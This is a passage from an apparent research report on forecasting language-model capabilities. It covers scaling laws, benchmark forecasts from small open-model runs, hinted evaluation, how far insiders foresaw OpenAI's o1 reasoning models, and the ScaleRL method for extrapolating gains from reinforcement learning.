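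Forecasts of task performance can also fail for reasons other than abrupt jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the rest jumped, fell, changed direction, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

Even a smooth metric may measure the wrong thing. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of 100 plus 278, for which 376 is a much better answer than −9.34. Both are wrong, however, and Wei has argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. The same is true of most of what people want from these models. A bank transfer, for example, needs every digit of the account number to be right.

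The smooth metric may not even rank models correctly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven models that almost always failed on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, by their loss on worked solutions. It compared this ranking with the true one, measured from thousands of attempts per problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the loss ranking scored 0.33. On a similar set of models for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, it scored −0.05. The test was severe because the models in each set were nearly equal in ability, but forecasters most need a substitute for accuracy when every small model scores close to zero. The paper proposes giving small models part of the answer until they start to succeed.

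The threshold for a sudden jump is also hard to predict. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Small errors in a loss forecast make this worse because they compound over a long answer. Suppose a task requires 100 correct tokens in a row and a new model's loss on them will be 0.02 per token. The model will succeed about 14% of the time, but a forecaster who predicts a loss of 0.04 will expect 2%. That 0.02 error would be hard to see on most loss charts. The forecaster also needs the loss on that task's answers, which may not follow the loss on general text.

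Loss and ability are still related. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models pretrained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes and architectures differ. But even a reliable relationship can be unknown at losses that no model has reached, and a laboratory's small runs may not help because they all stop at higher losses.

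Laboratories can also test only for abilities someone has thought of. Wei notes in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers do not specify emergent abilities during training, when the model is only trained to predict the next word. Ganguli and colleagues called this open-endedness and gave the example of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, so the game gave them unintended access to the whole model. Better metrics would not have warned its makers, and four years later Pachocki still described the next abilities as unknown.

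## Open-model experiments that forecast benchmark scores

AI companies rarely publish the results of their small training runs, so the best evidence of what small runs can predict comes from developers who release their models openly and from university groups who study those models. These researchers usually publish their forecasting formula, the small models' results and the forecast error. However, their models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, and most of their benchmarks are easier.

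### The two-step method

Accuracy is harder to predict than loss, so many of these forecasts have two steps. The forecaster first predicts the planned model's task loss (its average penalty on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions), then converts that loss into a score. Very small models can contribute to the first step because even a model that gets almost every question wrong has a task loss.

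Meta used this method for Llama 3, a family of open models released in 2024. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, engineers trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. They fitted a line relating compute to task loss, then an S-shaped curve relating task loss to accuracy. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an extrapolation ratio of 3,800. Meta reports that its forecast for ARC-Challenge was only slightly too low, but it gives no figure for the error and shows no forecasts for other benchmarks.

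The second step was easier than that ratio suggests. Meta fitted the S-shaped curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which was trained with about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The finished model also got 96.9% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, and near the top of an S-shaped curve, a moderate error in the predicted loss barely changes the score. Meta still used the method to choose training data. Engineers trained several small models on each candidate mixture of text, predicted how well a large model trained on it would perform, and then tried the most promising mixture on a larger model.

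Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method much more fully on OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same design and data as the large ones. The models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the team trained each size separately on one, two, five and ten times the Chinchilla amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter). The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which was 3.2% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter target model and 1.3% of the compute for the 13-billion-parameter target. The extrapolation ratios were about 80 and 200, respectively.

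For each benchmark, the researchers fitted two formulas:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first formula has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, with E for the floor, but L is the task loss. Bhagia and colleagues measured this loss per byte of text to reduce the effect of how the text is split into tokens. In the second formula, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the S-shaped curve, k sets the steepness, and a and b set the height of the two ends. The researchers also tested partly trained versions of the small models, which gave them about 1,400 points for fitting the second curve.

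*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that small models' accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, while loss per byte generally followed smoother trends.

The forecasts for OLMo 2 had these errors, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
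| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (finishing everyday descriptions) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The method did worst on ARC-Challenge, the benchmark Meta had used to show that it worked. The first step predicted too high a loss on both ARC tests, so the second step gave too low a score. Errors in the first step matter more where the second step's curve is steep. Near the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss changes the MMLU forecast by about 0.8 points and the HellaSwag forecast by about 1.7.

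When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with ordinary loss on web text, the ARC-Challenge errors fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but the HellaSwag errors rose to 3.7 and 4.7. This is a problem for forecasters, who have to choose a method before seeing the large model's scores.

The team looked for a way to identify unreliable forecasts in advance. Across ten tasks, those whose loss fluctuated more near the end of a small model's training tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82. Without one task, Winogrande, the correlation calculated from the published numbers drops to about 0.34, so fluctuating loss is at best a weak warning. The researchers had left Winogrande and one other task out of their main eight because the results were so noisy.

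Small models were no help in forecasting scores in the usual exam format, where a model sees all the options and picks a letter, because models only do better than chance at this once they have several billion parameters. The results in the table come from an easier format, in which researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. To forecast MMLU scores in the letter format, they had to use partly trained versions of the large models, from as late as halfway through training for the smaller of the two. Those forecasts were off by 0.3 and 0.4 points, but much of the money for training had already been spent by then.

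Shrinking the ladder to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the MMLU error from 1.3% of the true score to about 12%. The full ladder predicted a third target, with 32 billion parameters, reasonably well, though it used only 0.45% of that model's compute. Errors were higher overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

These results give a rough idea of how much private small runs help with forecasting. McAleese's forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score was off by 7 points, while the ladder's MMLU errors were below 1 point. But the comparison favors the ladder, because McAleese had to guess GPT-4's compute and the ladder used an easier question format.

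### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

A two-step forecast can go wrong at either step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried removing the middle step. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Its formula is

−log(Q) = A / C^α

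Here C is training compute, A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark, and Q is the score adjusted for guessing. On a test with four options, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%, because 40% is a fifth of the way from chance (25%) to a perfect score.

The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding ability, but it uses the logarithm of the overall score instead of averaging the logarithms for separate problems, so it predicts an actual test result. It produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 5%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74%.

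Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of larger ones. In their comparison of methods, its average error was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The formula was less accurate on some tasks, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, for which a separate table lists an error of 5.6 points.

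Bhagia and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion a year earlier, when their one-step formula gave average errors of more than 30 points. They had to estimate seven constants from only 16 finished models, which probably explains most of the difference. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple also had a simpler task, because they trained every model in this test on 20 tokens per parameter and could describe each run by its compute alone. That ratio varied among the OLMo models in the earlier study, so a formula for them also had to account for data and model size separately. The Apple team also offers a version of its law with separate terms for parameters and data, which had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs.

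The main weakness of the Apple study is its short range. The largest run it predicted used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting. To extrapolate by the same ratio, a company would need a single test run that used 15% of the final run's compute. The researchers also excluded results less than 5 points above chance because they were too noisy, so forecasters can't use the law to predict when models will first become able to do a task. The law also holds for only one mixture of training data at a time. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, scored at chance on code and mathematics.

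### Why many tasks do not follow a simple law

All of these experiments used benchmarks whose scores happen to be fairly predictable. In the 2025 reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues, 39% of tasks improved predictably, meaning that their scores closely followed a straight line once the researchers had applied a simple transformation to the loss. The other 61% aren't necessarily unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if an S-shaped curve described it better than a line, because S-shaped curves are hard to extrapolate from the flat part at the bottom. But Meta and the OLMo team used S-shaped curves.

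Whether a task looked regular depended partly on choices that had little to do with the models, such as the text used to measure loss. The researchers compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another web collection, RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both sets of models followed the same trend when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 appeared much better when loss was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training data looked better.

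Trends also depended on how the experiments were set up. Two research groups had trained models on some of the same data and tested them on ten of the same tasks, and the groups' results showed clearly different trends on three of those tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as loss improved in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different prompts and model designs, and one had given its models fewer answers to choose from. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues had to leave Social IQa out of their analysis because one group's testing software had contained an incorrect answer key.

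This problem mostly affects people who combine results from different sources, such as outsiders who fit a trend to several companies' published scores. They usually can't keep the data, prompts and answer format the same across models, or see when one of these has changed, whereas a laboratory can do both for its own small and large models.

### Newer methods

Two research groups have tried to use more information from each model than its average loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network that learns how scores typically develop during training. They trained it on 144 public training runs across six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. The network predicts the later scores of a new run from the scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

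The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic laws, which use an S-shaped curve to turn average loss into accuracy. The logistic laws had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave them the true future loss instead of a forecast. The network's uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate, with 77.6% of results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. The network identified the better of two training configurations 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws and 50% by chance.

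About 90% of the improvement in accuracy came from using a flexible network that took the run's earlier scores as input, and only about 10% came from the token probabilities. Because it relies on those scores, the method can help a company decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not whether to start one. It also covers only tasks in which the model chooses among fixed answers.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for metrics that predict benchmark performance better than loss does. They ran each model over expert solutions to benchmark problems and recorded statistics at every token, such as how uncertain the model was and whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. Combining ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gave them 80 candidate metrics.

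Patel and colleagues first used these metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. A weighted combination of the metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true performance, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for loss on general web text. They chose the weights using four of the benchmarks and tested them on the other two, but many of the models in the test had also been used to set the weights. All 18 models already existed, so this tested ranking rather than forecasting.

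Patel and colleagues tested their forecasts on one open model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 pretraining steps and predicted its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points with their metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. The gains were uneven, and on ARC-Easy the forecast from their metrics was off by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss was off by only 0.1. The test included none of the hard reasoning benchmarks, and they say it is an open question whether the same curves would hold across models of different sizes.

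Another of their experiments comes closer to what a laboratory does before a large run. For every pair among 25 training datasets, the researchers predicted which would produce the better model with 1 billion parameters. With one of the new metrics, they were right more than 85% of the time using tiny models with about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. To do as well with ordinary benchmark scores, they needed small models with over a tenth of the compute. A laboratory may care more about such choices than about the final model's exact score, and choosing correctly only requires getting the order right.

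### What carries over to frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories can train many more small models than these researchers, and the extra runs can make scaling laws more accurate. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they searched for good training settings. When they tried four combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some published failures of scaling laws may therefore be due to poor tuning, which a well-funded laboratory can avoid.

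In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Including related past runs in the prompt reduced the error on loss curves by 39%. Forecasts were much worse for runs with sparse records, and no method reliably identified runs that would fail. The study predicted loss and training rewards, not benchmark scores, but the results suggest that a large private archive of well-documented runs is valuable for forecasting.

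Laboratories can also write their own tests. A private test is less likely to have leaked into the training data, and it can be made long enough that a few answers barely affect the score. Changing the score by one percentage point takes five answers on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and about 140 on MMLU, which has about 14,000.

However, laboratories need forecasts for much harder tasks. By the middle of 2024, four leading models scored above 96% on ARC-Challenge, so forecasting such a benchmark would be of little use today. Small models may score zero on the tests that matter now. Researchers would then have no useful scores for fitting the Apple law, and could fit the second step of the two-step method only to the flat bottom of its curve. Most of the forecasts above also cover only pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change the scores.

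van Adrichem and colleagues have made the most progress on tasks that small models fail. They make a benchmark easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, hiding some of the solution's words, or mixing in the predictions of a stronger model. In one series of models, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero without hints until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. With half the words of each solution visible, models with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted one formula to compute and the amount of help together, and used it to predict the score with no help.

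Using only runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points. The model scored 25.9%, and an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same runs predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding runs of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the ordinary law's error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

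A laboratory could apply this method to much harder tests. However, the paper's main comparisons leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear. The method also needs correct solutions to show the small models, or a stronger model to supply the help. Correct solutions are easy to find for a mathematics contest, but don't exist for a research problem that nobody has solved.

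## OpenAI's o1: whether insiders foresaw reasoning models

All the forecasts so far assume that engineers will train the large model the same way as the small ones. OpenAI changed the method with o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. The full o1 followed in December. Metz (2024) wrote in Bloomberg's launch report that OpenAI had designed o1 to spend more time computing an answer before replying, and that the company called it "Strawberry" internally. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

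Whether insiders foresaw reasoning models depends on what counts as foresight. They might have expected a method of this kind to work eventually, or known that one already worked in small tests. To forecast o1's scores, they would also have needed to know how much the method would improve performance when scaled up.

OpenAI has said little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gives similar results. The model attempts a problem several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program checks the final answers, so nobody has to write good reasoning for the model to copy. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The training algorithm subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct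 attempt +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. It then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will get at least one right answer in only 8% of groups of eight, compared with 83% for a model that succeeds on 20%. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that is already fairly good, and tests on small models may reveal little about how well it would work on a large one.

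### What was public before the release

The basic idea was more than two years old. In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Google published *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They had a model write out its reasoning on each question, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, and trained the model on it. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. After several rounds, a model with 6 billion parameters did about as well on CommonsenseQA as a conventionally trained model 30 times its size.

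OpenAI had published related work too. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained one model to judge another's solutions to school math problems. Picking the best-rated of many attempts helped about as much as making the solution-writing model 30 times larger. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released in May 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a judge to rate each step of a solution. Choosing among up to 1,860 attempts per problem, this judge picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of contest problems, compared with 72% for a judge trained only on final answers. They deliberately left using RL to train the solution-writing model out of the paper, but called it a natural next step.

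Researchers also stated their plans publicly. In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told Wired that the company's Gemini model would combine the strengths of language models with those of systems like AlphaGo, its champion Go program. The next month Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing programs, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make such methods general. He accepted that answers might cost 1,000 times more to produce, but asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug. The notes to Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, recorded after o1's release, describe combining language models with AlphaGo-style RL as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

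The path to o1 was less direct than it looks in hindsight, because researchers were pursuing other ideas at the same time, and some of them didn't work. DeepSeek later reported that it had tried grading individual steps and searching through a tree of partial solutions, without much success. Its reasoning model R1 learned mainly from whether final answers were right. Someone who read OpenAI's papers closely in 2023 could easily have expected progress to come from step-by-step grading.

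### Q* and Strawberry

OpenAI's staff had seen results that the public had not. The best evidence comes from November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI then acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email. Q* reportedly did very well on basic mathematics tests. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, so the existence of Q* is better established than its part in the dismissal.

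The Information reported the same week that Jakub Pachocki and his colleague Szymon Sidor had built a model that solved mathematics problems it had not seen before. A demonstration had been circulating within the company. The Decoder (2023) recounts that, the day before he was dismissed, Altman said he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back the "veil of ignorance", most recently within the previous couple of weeks. He did not say what the latest occasion was. Earlier that month, he had said that language models needed another breakthrough because scaling alone would not be enough.

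Later accounts fit these reports. TechCrunch's August 2025 article *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* traces reasoning models back to MathGen, a team that was teaching models to solve school contest problems when Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022. After advances in 2023, OpenAI set up an "Agents" team under Daniel Selsam, and TechCrunch reports that the team's work contributed to o1. Lightman said on the Sequoia podcast that he was not fully convinced at the start, but became confident when the methods began to work and he read outputs in which the model approached problems differently. These accounts support 2023 as the year of the breakthrough, but they don't include the model's size or scores.

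| Event inside OpenAI | Date | When the press reported it |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves unfamiliar mathematics problems | By November 2023 | November 2023 |
| OpenAI sets up the Agents team | After the 2023 advances | August 2025 |
| An internal document describes Strawberry | By May 2024 | July 2024 |
| An internal model scores over 90% on MATH, a set of contest problems | By July 2024 | July 2024 |

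Outsiders heard about the project quickly but could learn little from the first reports. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, so doing well on basic mathematics was not new by that November. Insiders at OpenAI were presumably excited by how Q* solved the problems, but the press didn't know its method.

The leaks of July 2024 were much more informative. Reuters reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q* and that a source saw similarities to STaR. It also reported the MATH score, but could not determine whether Strawberry had produced it. OpenAI later reported that o1 scored 95% on MATH. An outsider who trusted the Reuters report could have predicted a score close to that two months earlier.

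### Flat loss and rising scores

A forecast of pretraining loss would have missed o1. Kaplan's charts from December 2026 include OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives matching figures with some rounding. The last column below adds Epoch AI's public scores as a check.

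| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

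"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for an update that Anthropic also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two companies' losses can't be compared. Strictly, the two indices can't be either, but here they agree to within about two points and show the same pattern.

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 while Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by about 0.08, according to the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and an earlier version of Epoch AI's index shows a rise of about seven points. At that rate, a drop of 0.002 would correspond to a rise of about 0.2 points. Cotra and Denain fit a single slow decline to OpenAI's losses from 2022 to early 2026, with no break when o1 arrived, so the jump wasn't visible in the longer trend either.

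The nearly equal losses suggest that o1 and o3 started from much the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. If so, the differences are more RL and more computation on each answer. A loss test can't detect the benefit of the extra computation, because the model must predict each token of a fixed text without first generating a chain of thought. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

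The Claude models show that only part of the gain came from reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, scored 2.9 points higher than its predecessor on Anthropic's index despite having the same loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, added another 7.6 points.

Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Even the lower bound is loose, because GPT-4.5, a larger pretraining run, had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score. A company that forecast GPT-4o's loss perfectly from small runs would have learned roughly how strong its starting point was, but could not have predicted from this the 15 points that o1 added.

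### The faster trend after o1

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found that they rose by 14 and 6 points a year respectively. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extending both lines to September 2025 widens the gap to 12.5 points. The initial jump accounts for less than two-fifths of that gap, and faster progress accounts for the rest.

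The break was not obvious at first. The old trend gave a 90% interval of about 127 to 138 for the next record-setting model in mid-September 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.8. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, above the interval's upper limit of about 139. Even this comparison favors the old trend, because Epoch AI fitted the line later and included models released as late as February 2025. A forecaster who had only the record-setters up to April 2024 would have seen a gain of 1.4 points in the 13 months since GPT-4 and might have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

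Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the acceleration is real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicts later results. On three measures (the index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and other models performed best. Reasoning models showed a jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the exact shape of the trend remains uncertain.

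The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML coding test, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. RL, longer reasoning and more computation per answer also arrived within a few months of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

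An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated slightly different rates, with progress rising from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The analysis also included older models, which may explain the higher starting rate. The early date may be partly an artefact, because a fitted trend that can bend but not jump must start bending before a sudden rise to reach the scores that follow. The same researchers dated the acceleration in METR's task lengths to October 2024.

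### What OpenAI's staff could have known

There is strong evidence that OpenAI's staff expected some method of this kind. Brown said on the Sequoia podcast that the company's leaders believed something in this direction had to work and kept investing after early setbacks. But this expectation gave them little advantage in forecasting, because Hassabis had described a similar plan in a magazine, and anyone could read STaR. Expecting a method is also little help in predicting when it will arrive, since someone who believed in STaR in March 2022 would have waited two and a half years for o1.

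There is also good evidence that by November 2023, about ten months before the release, some staff knew the method had worked in small tests. This evidence comes partly from press reports at the time, so it can't all be hindsight. But Brown said that much of the research on the way to o1 did not pan out. If staff were this excited several times a year about results that came to nothing, their excitement about Q* was weaker evidence of foresight than it now appears.

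It is much less clear that anyone knew how far the method would go. By September 2024 OpenAI had two useful curves, which it published with o1-preview. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest, rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent on RL in one curve and on each answer in the other. OpenAI removed the units from the compute axes, so only its staff could use the curves to plan the next model. But the curves covered only AIME, so OpenAI couldn't tell from them whether the gains would carry over to the dozens of other tests in a capability index. Sequoia wrote that o1 was better at mathematics than at writing essays.

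OpenAI planned in 2023 to register predictions, but it does not appear to have published any for o1. A public method for extrapolating the gains from RL, ScaleRL, came only in October 2025.

### What other laboratories knew

When OpenAI released o1-preview, no competitor was selling anything like it. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, judged o1 far better than every other language model on the market. But DeepSeek soon followed, previewing R1 ten weeks after o1-preview came out and releasing the finished model in January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. In Epoch AI's table, R1 scores 139.7, four points above o1-preview and three below o1.

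DeepSeek could hardly have copied o1 directly, because OpenAI hid the model's full chains of reasoning from users. But DeepSeek's researchers had already published the method of comparing several attempts at each problem in February 2024, when it raised a small model's score on MATH from 47% to 52%. That modest gain gave readers little reason to expect R1. OpenAI's release showed every competitor that much larger gains were possible, which was probably the most valuable thing DeepSeek learned from it. Once a laboratory knew this, working out how to achieve those gains was cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's RL training at about $300,000, not counting the pretrained model it already had.

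Google and Anthropic also released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview, Google with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December 2024 and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. They followed so soon that both had probably begun the work before o1-preview appeared, or at least had the tools ready. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that by November 2024, employees were telling reporters that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all shifting their attention from pretraining to methods such as multi-step reasoning.

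Companies that had reasoning models did not necessarily know what the models would lead to. In a January 2025 passage quoted by the newsletter Signal to Noise, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the type of reinforcement learning behind these models was new and that every company was still spending little on it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued in November 2026 that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024, and that the industry's trend followed OpenAI's because OpenAI had overtaken the other companies. Anthropic's trend did not steepen until late 2025.

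Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with no lasting change of pace when Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived. Over the eight months after Sonnet 4.5, the rate was about 22 points a year. nostalgebraist suspects this later acceleration was the same RL speed-up arriving late, although others credit AI's help with the research. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's staff had a working reasoning model for most of a year before the method changed their own trend. They may have underestimated the method, or not had enough chips or problems to train on to use it fully. Either way, they could not predict from having the method when the trend would change.

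### How much the early knowledge was worth

Extending the old trend to mid-December 2024 would have given a predicted index score of about 134, but o1 scored nearly 143. The error of about 8 points equals almost 16 months of progress at the old rate, so inside knowledge could have improved the forecast a lot.

If an OpenAI researcher in November 2023 had given Q* a 30% chance of working at full scale, and had known that success would add 8 points, their average forecast should have risen by only 2.4 points. In practice they didn't know the size of the gain, so knowing about Q* would mainly have helped them by widening their forecast range, with more weight on high scores. An outsider who took the Q* reports seriously could also have widened their range, though with less confidence.

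The research direction that led to o1 was public, but so were several others, and OpenAI's staff knew which one was working. This gave them an advantage for perhaps eight months, until leaks in July 2024 reduced it. The advantage shrank again when OpenAI released o1-preview, because the company also published test scores for the full o1, almost three months before customers could use that model.

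## ScaleRL: extrapolating gains from reinforcement learning

Other companies released reasoning models within months of o1, but for another year they had no public method for predicting how much a model would improve with more RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that forecasts the later part of a long RL run from the earlier part. The researchers did most of the work at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Their method extrapolates much less far than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which came from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

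### The S-shaped curve

In most of the experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of these, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each one 16 times. To the overall pass rate, R, they fitted the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. The standard run of ScaleRL, the researchers' final recipe, had a B of 1.92, so going from 10% to 90% of the eventual gain takes about ten times as much compute.

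The kind of power law used for pretraining gave unreliable predictions here. When the researchers fitted one to the first half of their longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out more of the early data, the predicted ceiling fell to 74%. The S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% in both cases.

That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest, and refitting it to the whole run raised the estimated ceiling by only one point, to 65.5%. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise. The method also worked on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

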